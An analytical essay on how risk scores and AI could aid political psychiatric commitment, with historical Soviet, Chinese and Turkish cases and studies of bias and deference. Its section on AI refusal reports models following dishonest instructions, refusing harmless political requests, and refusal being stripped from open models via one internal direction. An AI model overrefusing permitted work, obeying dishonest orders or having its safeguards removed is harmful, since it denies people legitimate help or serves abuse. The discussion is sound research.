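Police could misuse a tool without altering it. Suppose they send all 500 petitioners in the imaginary district to be assessed, and none of them is dangerous. A tool with a specificity of 97% wrongly flags 3% of people who are not dangerous, so it will flag about 15 of the petitioners. It would flag the same share of any other harmless group, but the police sent only petitioners. Each of the 15 files will contain a genuine result from a respectable tool, and an audit of the tool would find no bias against petitioners.

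The police could also request repeated assessments of the same person. If the assessments were independent, a harmless person assessed five times would have a 14% chance of being flagged at least once. Real assessments of the same person tend to give similar results, so the true figure would be lower.

Police had Adrian Schoolcraft involuntarily committed in New York, and Mr Li in China, without using software. Adding a risk tool to either procedure would take little extra effort.

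A score can also be produced after officials have decided whom to target. Turkut and Yıldız interviewed ten former Turkish officers, one of whom had worked for three months in the unit that ran the FETÖ-Meter. He said it was built on blacklists from before the coup attempt, and that some of the officers on them were already dead. Almost half of the ten had been abroad on the night of the coup attempt.

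All ten interviewees had lost their careers and left the country, so they had reasons to think the worst of the system. Some also believed that the government had staged the coup. But Yaycı himself said that he had begun work on such a system seven or eight years earlier. The claim that people were selected before they were scored is plausible, though ten interviews are too few to establish it for thousands of dismissals.

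### Records that feed the next score

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. Each day they patrol the district with more recorded crime, and they record one crime wherever they go. After a hundred days the figures are 111 and 10, so the first district looks far more dangerous even though the two have the same amount of crime.

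*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) uses a mathematical model to prove why predictive policing systems can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. Including crimes reported by the public weakens the effect but does not remove it. The paper also shows that correcting the data a system receives can prevent the loop. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) cites work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac on PredPol, a commercial program that identified predominantly Black neighbourhoods as crime hotspots. Arrests in those neighbourhoods then became new training data.

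The loop could be worse for commitment than for policing, because a patrol has to find a crime before recording one, whereas a commitment is itself the outcome that the model predicts. If police in the imaginary district used the model's flags to commit 100 petitioners the following year, the recorded rate for petitioners would rise to 20%. The model would seem to have become more accurate, and nobody would learn how many of the 100 would have been fine at home.

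Some designs could produce even more false alarms. The China Media Project describes a Fujian Police Academy patent for a system that detects gatherings before they become protests. When the system misses an incident, it reviews the recordings to improve. If nobody corrected its false alarms as carefully, it would flag more and more harmless crowds.

Records can also cause harm far from where someone wrote them. Gooding and Maker recount that Canadian police kept information about people who had harmed themselves or attempted suicide. It reached US border authorities, who used it to refuse several Canadians entry. This didn't require a model, but one could use thousands of such records at once.

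### Bias in language models

A language model asked to assess a patient might react to the patient's politics even if nobody had trained it on politically motivated involuntary commitments. The closest test is in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (Panda, Bose and Joshi, 2026). The researchers invented 50 patients and had four models score each one's risk of hospitalisation. Each profile began with 15 mostly medical and social facts, such as diagnosis and hours of sleep. The researchers then added up to 50 facts they considered irrelevant, five at a time.

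In most conditions, the scores moved further from their starting point as irrelevant facts accumulated, and the first five facts had the largest effect. GPT-4o mini was affected under all four wordings of the instructions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was affected under only one. Some of the models' explanations sounded like moral judgements presented as medicine. In one response, a model lowered a patient's risk score because the patient picked up litter, which it called a healthy lifestyle choice. In another, a model raised a patient's score because the patient had a driving licence.

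Panda and colleagues included political ideology and voting in their list of irrelevant facts, but they added facts at random and reported no separate result for either. Their test therefore cannot show whether a model rates socialists or non-voters as more likely to need hospitalization. A few of the "irrelevant" facts, such as exercise and relationship status, may also have some medical relevance. None of the four models is among the strongest now available.

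Other studies have tested whether a patient's social position affects what models recommend. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* collected 136,000 answers from ten models about patients with digestive complaints. The odds that a model would recommend a mental health assessment were about 50% higher for low-income or unemployed patients, and 63% higher for homeless Black patients. Some of these recommendations might be useful, since homeless people have more mental illness on average. But a model would also be more likely to recommend an assessment for a petitioner made homeless by a land dispute.

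*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reviewed 11 studies that examined race. Some found racial bias, while others found little or none. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared models with psychologists and psychiatrists on disability assessments and, as its title indicates, found that the models shared human bias and inconsistency.

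A model's advice can also vary with who describes the patient. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models the same 19 cases as a clinician, a relative or the patient might describe them. Many models answered clinicians as if in a professional consultation, and gave relatives and patients simpler, more hedged advice. The writing style changed along with the speaker, so either could have caused the difference. The study did not include a police officer's account, which is often the first one a hospital receives in a political case.

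*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested models outside medicine and found that Chinese-developed models refused 42% of anti-government requests even when these had little potential to mobilise anyone. In a separate test, three of the models correctly recognised such criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time. The models could tell an opinion from a call to protest, but often refused both. This is only indirect evidence about risk scores, because refusing to write a political text is very different from diagnosing its author.

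Nobody appears to have published a test that changes only a patient's political beliefs, or only how often the patient has complained, and measures the effect on a psychiatric judgement. Researchers could adapt the method in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,152 matched case descriptions that varied in traits such as gender, race and age. For example, two descriptions could be identical except that the patient has written forty letters to the mayor in one and none in the other.

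### How much would AI add?

There is a good case that an AI risk score would add little. A Soviet Party secretary had Yu. I. Sobolev committed with one phone call, and software could not have made that process much shorter. The Turkish navy scored hundreds of thousands of people with a spreadsheet. Governments also have easier ways than psychiatry to silence people. When Turkey and Xinjiang had scores for people they distrusted, they used dismissals, prisons and camps.

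A fixed tool might even protect some critics. Someone with no history of violence would score low on most forensic instruments, and a lawyer could show that score to a judge. Without a tool, the judge might have only the opinion of a psychiatrist the police had chosen.

The evidence that tools restrain officials is weak, however. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) studied a large Texas county that introduced risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but the effect disappeared within two months. Before the 2017 change at ICE, officers rejected well over half of the software's recommendations to release someone, but almost none of its recommendations to detain. The settings differ, but both results suggest that a high score may harm a dissident more than a low score would protect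 them.

AI would also not remove the main costs of commitment. A hospital still needs a bed, nurses and a doctor willing to sign, and police still have to bring the person in. Kang describes the Yangs, a farming family in eastern China who have petitioned for years over their land. Police monitor their messages and travel and have repeatedly stopped them on the way to Beijing. According to the charges against them, this cost about $37,000. Surveillance helped police find the family, but officers still had to fetch them.

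AI could greatly reduce the work of finding people to examine. The FETÖ-Meter needed facts that fitted into spreadsheet cells. A language model can read millions of clinic notes, complaint letters and social media posts, a job that would once have taken a large staff. Gooding and Maker argue that AI raises largely the same problems as older risk tools but differs in speed, scale and opacity. AI could also keep the search running continuously. In 2019 senior officials in the Trump administration heard a proposal called SAFEHOME to explore whether phones and smartwatches could reveal when mentally ill people were about to become violent. The administration did not adopt it.

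A score can also make a decision look neutral. Xinjiang officers heard that "computers cannot lie", although engineers had to fix a software bug that had put hundreds of people in the high-risk category. The system flagged Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist at a military hospital there, after she visited her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss thought the flag was a mistake until he saw her name in the system, and then told her she would end up in the camps. Psychiatric diagnosis made Soviet commitments look neutral too, but a psychiatrist had to sign each diagnosis and a journalist could later ask that psychiatrist why, whereas officials using a score can each say that the decision came from somewhere else.

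A model would change little for dissidents the police already know, such as Song Zaimin. It would matter more for people the police had never heard of but whose clinic notes or online posts resembled those of petitioners the police had committed before.

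## Would doctors, judges or the software itself refuse?

Committing someone for political reasons requires several people to cooperate. A psychiatrist has to sign a diagnosis, a judge or hospital usually has to approve the detention, and nurses have to keep the patient on the ward. Any of them can refuse, and some Soviet doctors did. Software could weaken this check if doctors or judges who would have hesitated defer to a score, or if officials hand some of the work to an AI system that does whatever they ask.

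### Doctors who refused

In General Pyotr Grigorenko's case, the investigators had chosen the first doctors who resisted. Four of them, led by Professor Fyodor Detengof, examined him in Tashkent in August 1969 and found him sane. According to the diary Grigorenko smuggled out of a KGB prison, condensed in A Chronicle of Current Events' *Grigorenko’s prison diary, February 1970 (12.1)* (1970), the examination lasted about three hours, and at one point a colleague told Detengof that he was quite wrong and the others checked. The second commission, at the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, had much the same records and a few more test results. It declared him insane after spending twenty minutes with him.

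At the trial in February 1970, Detengof withdrew his opinion and fully endorsed the Moscow one, although he had not observed Grigorenko since giving his own. The judge refused to call another of the Tashkent doctors or appoint a third commission, according to A Chronicle of Current Events' *The trial of P.G. Grigorenko, February 1970 (12.2)* (1970). Nobody ever formally overturned the Tashkent finding. A second-hand account suggests that Detengof was pressured. In *Memories of Fyodor Fyodorovich Detenhof*, Shakir-Aliev reports a colleague's recollection that Detengof flew to Moscow for a day and came back distraught.

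JTA's *Soviet Jewish Psychiatrist Writes of Ordeals in Labor Camp* reported that Semyon Gluzman, a young psychiatrist in Kyiv, turned down a post at a special psychiatric hospital because he knew how it treated dissidents. Then in 1971 he and two others wrote an unofficial report on Grigorenko without meeting him. They concluded that the authorities had hospitalised him for political reasons, with no medical justification. A court sentenced Gluzman in October 1972 to seven years in a labour camp and three in internal exile. In the camp he and Vladimir Bukovsky wrote a psychiatric manual for dissidents.

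Alexander Voloshanovich, a psychiatrist near Moscow, examined people for the dissidents' Working Commission. He recalled in *Dr Alexander Voloshanovich* that he found no justification for compulsory detention in any of his 40 cases, even allowing for different ideas of mental illness. After he told Western journalists about the first 27, an official medical commission came to his hospital and asked for the patients' names. He agreed to cooperate further only if an independent observer from the World Psychiatric Association was present, and the commission "disappeared without trace". He was certain that letters from Western psychiatrists had protected him. In February 1980 the authorities suddenly let him emigrate, and five days later they arrested Vyacheslav Bakhmin, a leading member of the group.

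Anatoly Koryagin, who replaced him, had less protection. The authorities arrested him in February 1981, and a court in Kharkiv sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. The New York Review of Books noted that his sentence was longer than those of other members, evidently because he was the group's only psychiatrist and the authorities wanted to frighten his colleagues.

### What refusal achieved

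A doctor's refusal often did little for the patient, because officials could go to another doctor. Koryagin declared the miners' activist O. Nikitin mentally fit in September 1980, but four months later the authorities put Nikitin in a special hospital anyway, according to Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *KORYAGIN, Anatoly Ivanovych*. Grigorenko's compulsory treatment lasted until June 1974, when a Moscow court ended it after he had a series of heart attacks (A Chronicle of Current Events' *Psychiatric Hospitals, July 1974 (32.13)* (1974)). Chinese police also found a second psychiatrist for Mr Li.

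An official can obtain a false diagnosis even when most psychiatrists would refuse to sign one. If four in five would refuse, and each decided independently, an official who asked ten at random would have an 89% chance of finding at least one who would sign (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Soviet investigators could avoid this search by sending the case to the Serbsky Institute.

The refusals did more good abroad. Gluzman's imprisonment prompted Western psychiatric associations to act and led to the World Psychiatric Association's condemnation of Soviet psychiatry in 1977, according to *Semyon Gluzman and the Unraveling of Soviet Psychiatry*. Almost all of Voloshanovich's reports went to Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists. A doctor who refused and wrote down why left evidence that foreign colleagues could compare with the official diagnosis. That evidence took years to help anyone, and its effect depended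 on people in other countries caring.

Gluzman (2001), in *Law and Psychiatry*, wrote that a doctor in a totalitarian state had to be a "silent cog", whose only alternatives were death, emigration or prison. His own career suggests this is a little too bleak. He had turned down the hospital post years before his arrest, and his prison sentence followed a report that circulated underground. Detengof kept teaching for several years after the Tashkent examination. Refusing quietly may have been much safer than refusing publicly, but it gave outsiders nothing to use.

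### An experiment with biased advice

A doctor can refuse only if something about the case seems wrong, and may not look for problems if a computer has already rated the patient dangerous. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested how biased advice affects people responding to mental health emergencies.

The researchers recruited 438 clinicians and 516 lay people online. Each participant read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in distress, then chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. For each participant and call, they randomly described the man as white or African-American, and either as Muslim or with no mention of religion.

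One group received no advice. The other four received it from a language model, GPT-2, which was either unbiased or much more likely to suggest the police for African-American and Muslim men. Each version gave its advice either as a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", or as a notice that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence, with no suggested action.

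The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A value of 1 means the man's race or religion made no difference, and a higher value means participants called the police on that group more often.

| Participants and man described | No advice | Unbiased recommendation | Biased recommendation | Unbiased flag | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American man | 0.84 | 0.72 | 1.54 | 0.99 | 1.12 |
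| Clinicians, Muslim man | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.49 | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Lay people, African-American man | 1.10 | 0.89 | 1.55 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Lay people, Muslim man | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.72 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Only the four values for biased recommendations differ significantly from 1. A value of 1.54 means, for example, that if clinicians would call the police on 30% of white men, they would call the police on about 40% of African-American men in the same situation. Clinical training made no clear difference.

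Adam and colleagues also found that a recommendation to call the police nearly tripled the odds that clinicians would do so, whether the model was biased (odds ratio 2.82) or not (2.74). A flag from the unbiased model had a smaller effect (1.57), and a flag from the biased one had no measurable effect (0.87). Perhaps the biased model raised so many flags that clinicians found them unreasonable.

There is therefore strong evidence that wording changes how far people follow a model, but weaker evidence that flags remove the racial bias. For clinicians judging African-American men, the difference between the results for biased recommendations (1.54) and biased flags (1.12) could be due to chance. Participants with no advice may also have seemed unbiased because the summaries stated race and religion so openly that people were on their guard. Participants also faced no real consequences from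 their decisions.

A hospital could also turn a neutral flag into a recommendation without changing the software, by requiring staff to detain everyone who scores above a threshold unless they justify an exception in writing. Adam and colleagues note that some American courts already attach recommended actions to risk scores.

### Does experience or an explanation help?

Later research shows that experience somewhat helps doctors resist wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced radiologists' from 82.3% to 45.5%.

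Pathologists seemed more resistant in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw advice from an AI system. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. But the 560 include cases in which the advice was right, so this figure can't be compared with the mammogram results. Their revised estimates crossed the clinical cut-off only 67 times, and more than half of those changes were for the worse. Time pressure did not make such mistakes more frequent, though it seemed to make them larger.

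Reasons and references can make bad advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. But physicians resisted wrong answers only 35% of the time when the advice came with a supporting citation, compared with 92% when it didn't. The physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the answer, so some may have decided that it did because they already agreed with the answer. A randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that systematically biased advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and that visual explanations did not solve the problem.

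None of these experiments concerned commitment, where the effect could be worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check. A psychiatrist cannot check a prediction of violence next year the way a radiologist can recheck a mammogram. Seniority may not help much. In *Identifying psychiatrist characteristics associated with likelihood of recommending involuntary hospitalization for patients*, Lavie, Lee and Jacobson (2026) gave written cases to 246 American psychiatrists and trainees and found no link between years of experience and willingness to commit. They did not test whether experience helps a psychiatrist resist a wrong score.

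### Judges often override scores

Judges seem less obedient than the clinicians in these experiments. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that releases rose only slightly and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. The Texas scores described earlier had a similarly short-lived effect.

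Judges who override a score do not necessarily make better or more consistent decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated that 90% of judges in an American city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to depart from a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

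A judge who overrides a risk score protects a dissident only if the score was high. If it was low, the judge is discarding the only evidence in the dissident's favour. Bail studies cannot show which kind of override would be more common in political cases. American bail judges are also more independent than judges in Russia or China, and a bail decision lasts only until trial.

### Loomis and Ewert

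Two supreme courts have considered what a prisoner can demand when officials use a risk score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, and the judge mentioned them before giving him six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company kept its method secret.

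The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also could not be the deciding factor in whether a person could live safely under supervision. The court required written warnings with every score, including that the method is a trade secret, that scores describe groups, and that some studies have raised concerns about how the tool classifies minority offenders.

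This protects defendants less than it seems to. A judge can be influenced by a high score and still sincerely give other reasons for the sentence, and an appeal court will see only those reasons. The warnings advise the judge to be careful, but the defendant cannot learn from them how the program weighed each answer.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner serving a life sentence, challenged five risk assessment tools, including the Static-99 and the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide. He argued that nobody had shown they were accurate for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the prison service had broken its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information accurate, because it had known of these concerns for years without investigating them.

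The court did not find that the tools were biased, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. But the ruling is more useful than *Loomis* to someone who suspects a tool but cannot examine how it works, because it puts the burden of research on the institution that uses the tool. A petitioner who has been committed could similarly ask whether anyone has checked that the score means the same thing for people who complain about officials as for others. However, *Ewert* rests on a Canadian prison statute, and neither ruling covers civil commitment.

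### Short hearings and agreeable judges

Even a sceptical judge needs time to question a forecast. In *Parham v. J.R.* (1979), a case about parents committing their children, the US Supreme Court cited research showing that adult commitment hearings lasted an average of 3.8 to 9.2 minutes. The justices took this as a reason to doubt that formal hearings offered much protection, and decided that children did not need one before admission. The same figures could equally be a reason for longer hearings. They are almost fifty years old, and practice varies between courts.

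A lawyer can hardly establish in nine minutes what data a model was trained on, who chose its threshold and whether the patient's police contacts came from protests. It is easiest to ask the psychiatrist whether the score is reasonable, but the psychiatrist may have relied on it too.

Judges also seldom depart from expert opinion in related cases. Zapf, Hubbard and colleagues (2004), in *Have the Courts Abdicated Their Responsibility for Determination of Competency to Stand Trial to Clinicians?*, compared 328 decisions in Alabama with the experts' reports and found that the court agreed 99.7% of the time. Most of those reports may have been right, and deciding whether a defendant can follow a trial differs from predicting danger. New York's courts are only a little more resistant, denying 4.4% of petitions for compulsory outpatient treatment. In bail cases, by contrast, judges often ignore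 the software. If a psychiatrist adopts a score and presents it as a clinical opinion, judges may defer to it as they do to doctors.

### Could an AI system refuse?

Most of the risk tools described so far cannot refuse anything. The Danish commitment model turns a patient's records into a number, and the Turkish navy's spreadsheet did the same with union membership. Only language models can refuse, because their developers can train them to decline some requests. A hospital or police force might use such a model to search files for suspects, summarise a patient's history or draft a medical certificate.

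Some developers and researchers want these models to act as a political check. Anthropic argues in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials. Replacing those people with AI would remove that check, so Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help, as one of the "many hands" such seizures have needed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) similarly warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that leaders who can replace soldiers and civil servants with loyal AI systems would no longer need the cooperation of people who might refuse.

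This argument applies fairly well to political commitment, because political commitment has always relied on a chain of ordinary professionals. But it mostly concerns coups and other large seizures of power. A state can commit its critics one at a time, and a request to assess one vocal petitioner does not resemble a seizure of power.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue for a different standard, under which developers would design AI agents to refuse to break important laws even when their users order it, especially when the agents work for a government. This could help in China, where hospitals skipped the legally required examination in most of the cases Mou and Gardner could check. An admissions system that would not register a patient without an examination report would at least force someone to produce one. The standard would do little in Russia,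 where an investigator, an expert commission and a judge can each follow the legal code and still send a critic of the war to hospital.

AI refusal would also differ from human refusal in scale. Psychiatrists may disagree with one another, but hospitals using the same model with the same instructions will usually get much the same answer. If the model reliably refused, officials could not simply try another hospital. If it complied, no one in the system would hold out as the Tashkent commission did.

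### Why software may be a poor objector

A model usually has only the file to work from. The doctors who examined Grigorenko in Tashkent could talk to him for three hours and argue about what they saw. A model asked to summarise a petitioner's record might be given three police contacts, a diagnosis of paranoia and a note that he is "hostile and preoccupied with officials", with nothing to show that the police had started the dispute. Gluzman also worked from documents, but he knew whose case it was and how Soviet hospitals treated dissidents.

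The owner of the system also decides what it should refuse. Anthropic's constitution does not fully cover some models that the company trains for specialised uses, and a government can build or buy a model with no such rules. Developers can also train a model to refuse requests in ways that serve the state. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* found that Chinese-developed models declined many harmless requests to criticise the government. A model might therefore refuse to help a petitioner write a complaint and then help the police assess her.

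Anyone who downloads an open model can change it. Adam and colleagues needed only 2,000 short example sentences to make GPT-2 consistently biased. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) largely switched off refusal in 13 open chat models by removing one pattern from each model's internal calculations, with little effect on its other abilities. A police force with a competent engineer would therefore not have to accept a model that refused its requests.

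There seems to be no published test of whether models would refuse to help commit someone for political reasons. The closest evidence comes from a study of cheating, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), which gave human agents and language models instructions to misreport results for someone else's profit. The models followed outright dishonest instructions far more often than the people did. Explicit prohibitions reduced this, and worked best when they named the specific act. The models tested are now old, and cheating at a game for money is very different from psychiatry. But the result is a reason not to assume that a model will behave like a conscientious employee unless someone has trained and tested it to do so.

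A model that refused too readily would harm patients. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 requests for commitment are political, and that a model refuses 80% of those but also, by mistake, 5% of the ordinary ones. It would refuse 4 political requests and about 50 ordinary ones. More than nine in ten refusals would delay help for someone in crisis, such as a man who has stopped drinking because he believes the intelligence service has poisoned his water. In the four political cases, a determined doctor could still write the certificate by hand.

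## How can outsiders detect political misuse?

A political commitment can leave the same paperwork as a medical one, because the same doctors and judges sign it. Outsiders who suspect misuse can instead examine the patient again, check whether local doctors diagnose by the same rules as doctors elsewhere, or check whether government critics are committed more often than comparable people.

### The American delegation of 1989

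In February and March 1989, an American delegation re-examined people whom the Soviet authorities had allegedly committed for political reasons. According to Human Rights Watch, the American Psychiatric Association wanted to use only cases it had verified, but the State Department pressed it to add others. The combined list had 37 names. Four dropped out because of death, emigration, transfer to an ordinary prison or lack of information.

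The Soviet authorities discharged 17 of the other 33 before or during the visit. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Continue, Americans Say* reports that these releases came in the three months between the Americans' request and their arrival. Some of the 17 might have gone home anyway, since Gorbachev's government was already releasing political prisoners. But it seems unlikely that half the people on the list recovered so soon after foreigners asked to see them.

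Soviet officials claimed that the released patients were unavailable, but the dissident Alexander Podrabinek helped the delegation reach them. It eventually examined 12 of them, along with 15 people still in hospital. According to the guide to the delegation's papers, Arthur J. Morris Law Library's *Loren Roth and the abuse of psychiatry and psychiatrists collection*, the Americans brought their own interpreters, videotaped the interviews and collected urine samples to check whether hospitals had overmedicated anyone.

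Loren Roth, who led the psychiatric team, describes the negotiations in *Jonas Rappeport* (2021), a tribute to one of the examiners. Soviet psychiatrists wanted to interview each patient first, or jointly with the Americans. Roth refused because they might intimidate the patients, and the dispute nearly ended the visit. Under the final agreement, Soviet psychiatrists could watch each interview in silence, then question the patient and discuss the case. The Americans saw released patients in a hotel.

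Each of the three examining teams had a research psychiatrist, a forensic expert and a psychiatrist who had trained in the Soviet Union before emigrating. Interviews often lasted five hours. The teams used structured interviews, in which examiners ask set questions and apply written criteria, to look for psychotic and personality disorders. They also wrote a questionnaire for the trip, covering each person's arrest, legal rights, treatment and any history of dangerous behaviour. They checked the answers with relatives where possible.

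The Americans concluded that five of the 15 hospitalised patients had no mental disorder under American or international criteria. Two of the five were still in hospital under Article 70, the law against anti-Soviet agitation. Of the 12 released patients, nine showed no sign of a past or present disorder, and three had fairly mild symptoms that would not normally justify commitment in the West.

That makes 14 of the 27 people without a disorder. Soviet doctors had diagnosed schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder in 24 of the 27, so at least 11 of the 14 must have had one of these diagnoses. Some of the recorded symptoms help explain why. Psychiatric News quotes the delegation's report on "unitary activity", a high level of commitment to one cause, such as political reform. One patient had supposedly failed to adapt to society because he could not live in it without being arrested.

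The delegation counted five healthy patients. Human Rights Watch lists five and adds a sixth, Ilchenko, a recently admitted Ukrainian activist whom the hospital released the day after the Americans left. *Soviet Psychiatry and Human Rights* (1990), an article on the delegation's findings, reports that four of the five went free within a few months and the fifth moved from a special hospital to an ordinary one.

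### How strong was the delegation's evidence?

The Soviet reply came from the Foreign Ministry. According to The New York Review of Books, the psychiatric leader Marat Vartanyan had wanted an aggressive rebuttal, but the ministry thought a reasonable tone would help the Soviet psychiatric society rejoin the World Psychiatric Association. The ministry conceded that some shortcomings might remain but denied deliberate, systematic abuse. It also suggested that the Americans had taken every patient's statements at face value, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Have Been Cut, Team Says*.

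This objection has some force for events before the patients' arrests. The delegation had no working access to police files, and Soviet officials delivered some medical records late or not at all. Relatives could confirm parts of a patient's story, but they might also want to protect the patient. The objection is much weaker for the patients' mental state in 1989, because the Americans observed that directly, with Soviet psychiatrists in the room.

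Some patients may also have been correctly diagnosed years earlier and since recovered. This might explain a few of the 14, but it would not justify keeping the five in hospital.

The delegation also could not estimate how common political commitment was, because it had chosen alleged victims, not a random sample of patients. The mix of healthy and ill people depended on who had supplied the names. Human Rights Watch says that nine of the hospitalised patients had severe psychotic disorders, most of whom came from the State Department's list. A list of only the psychiatric association's verified cases would probably have included a higher share of healthy people.

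Fear may have distorted the evidence too. Reddaway, who travelled with the delegation, reports that patients in two special hospitals said staff had threatened to punish them if they criticised the hospital. In Kazan, two young psychiatrists started to tell the visitors what the hospital had concealed, but its deputy director threw the pair out of the delegation's hotel. Roth found the people on the list surprisingly willing to talk, but the delegation had negotiated special protection for them that other patients did not have.

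The Americans also did not publish their report until July, and the State Department had obtained a promise that nobody would speak to the press before then. Soviet officials meanwhile claimed that the visit had cleared them. In May, leaders of the World Psychiatric Association gave the Soviet society provisional membership without seeing the report. Soviet officials had promised to publish it in Russian, but still had not by the following year.

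### Comparing diagnoses with a fixed standard

Re-examination depends on the new doctors' judgement. A computer program can remove some of that judgement by applying the same rules to every patient. The World Health Organization tried this in its International Pilot Study of Schizophrenia, which began in 1966 and covered 1,202 patients at centres in nine countries, including the Soviet Union and the United States.

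Psychiatrists at each centre interviewed patients using a standard examination and rated their symptoms. A program called CATEGO then assigned each patient to a diagnostic class. *Two-year follow-up of the patients included in the WHO International Pilot Study* (Sartorius, Jablensky and Shapiro, 1977) reports that the program agreed with the psychiatrists' diagnoses for 87% of patients. Agreement was high at seven centres but only fair in Moscow and Washington.

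The usual explanation is that psychiatrists in both cities used a broader concept of schizophrenia. The United States had no Soviet-style system for declaring dissidents ill, so a broad diagnosis alone is poor evidence of a political motive. Soviet psychiatrists also defended their broad diagnosis as part of a scientific tradition. *Sluggish schizophrenia in the modern classification of mental illness* (1989) traces that tradition to the Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler in 1911.

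A second opinion from a colleague may reveal little, because doctors with the same training can agree with one another and still all diagnose too broadly. In the study, two psychiatrists at the same centre who watched the same interview agreed on a diagnosis of schizophrenia 91.3% of the time on average.

CATEGO had a similar weakness because it relied on what the interviewing doctor recorded. The symptom list included a delusion of "special mission". If a psychiatrist recorded a dissident's plan for political reform under that heading, the program would process it the same way as a patient's belief that God had appointed him to end the war. William Carpenter, a member of the 1989 delegation, told Psychiatric News that Soviet doctors could have misused any diagnostic manual, including the American one.

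Sartorius and colleagues did not compare dissidents with other patients, and their sample was not designed to represent psychiatric patients. A test for political bias would need both groups from the same hospital. Suppose 70% of ordinary patients' diagnoses met a fixed standard, but only 20% of dissidents' did. Doctors who defined illness broadly would do so for both groups, so this could not easily explain the gap. If 70% met the standard in each group, the doctors were probably judging dissidents' symptoms like everyone else's, though police might still be choosing which ill people to bring in.

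### Why a rising count is not enough

Human rights groups usually publish the number of dissidents in hospital, and that number can grow just because the state prosecutes more people. One researcher Meduza interviewed suspected that this explained the recent rise in Russia. The invented figures below show two ways a country could go from 10 treatment orders in political cases to 30.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, if prosecutions rise | Year 2, if psychiatric misuse rises |
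|---|---|---|---|
| Political defendants | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Political defendants ordered into treatment | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Rate among political defendants | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| All defendants | 200,000 | 202,000 | 200,000 |
| All defendants ordered into treatment | 2,000 | 2,020 | 2,020 |
| Rate among all defendants | 1% | 1% | 1.01% |

If only prosecutions rise, political defendants are still no more likely than other defendants to be sent for treatment. Repression may be widespread, but the figures don't show that psychiatry is a growing part of it. If misuse rises, the rate at which courts send political defendants for treatment triples, while the general rate barely changes. At the general rate, courts would have sent about 10 political defendants for treatment, so the other 20 need explaining.

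Misuse is possible even if courts order treatment for political defendants at the same rate as for all defendants, because the larger group includes people who attacked someone while psychotic. Most political defendants in this invented country are charged over something they wrote or said. If courts order treatment for 0.3% of other non-violent defendants, a 1% rate for political defendants is more than three times what one would expect. Auditors should therefore compare political defendants with others facing similarly serious non-violent charges, and adjust for psychiatric history if they can.

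They can also find out which stage produces the difference. Suppose investigators send 15% of political defendants for psychiatric examination but only 5% of all defendants, and experts find a fifth of each group not responsible. Then 3% of political defendants are found not responsible, compared with 1% of all defendants. The gap comes from the investigators' referrals, but the experts may still have treated the groups differently. If investigators were referring political defendants on weaker grounds, the experts should have found a smaller share of them not responsible. An equal share could mean that more political defendants really were ill, or that the experts had lowered their standard for them.

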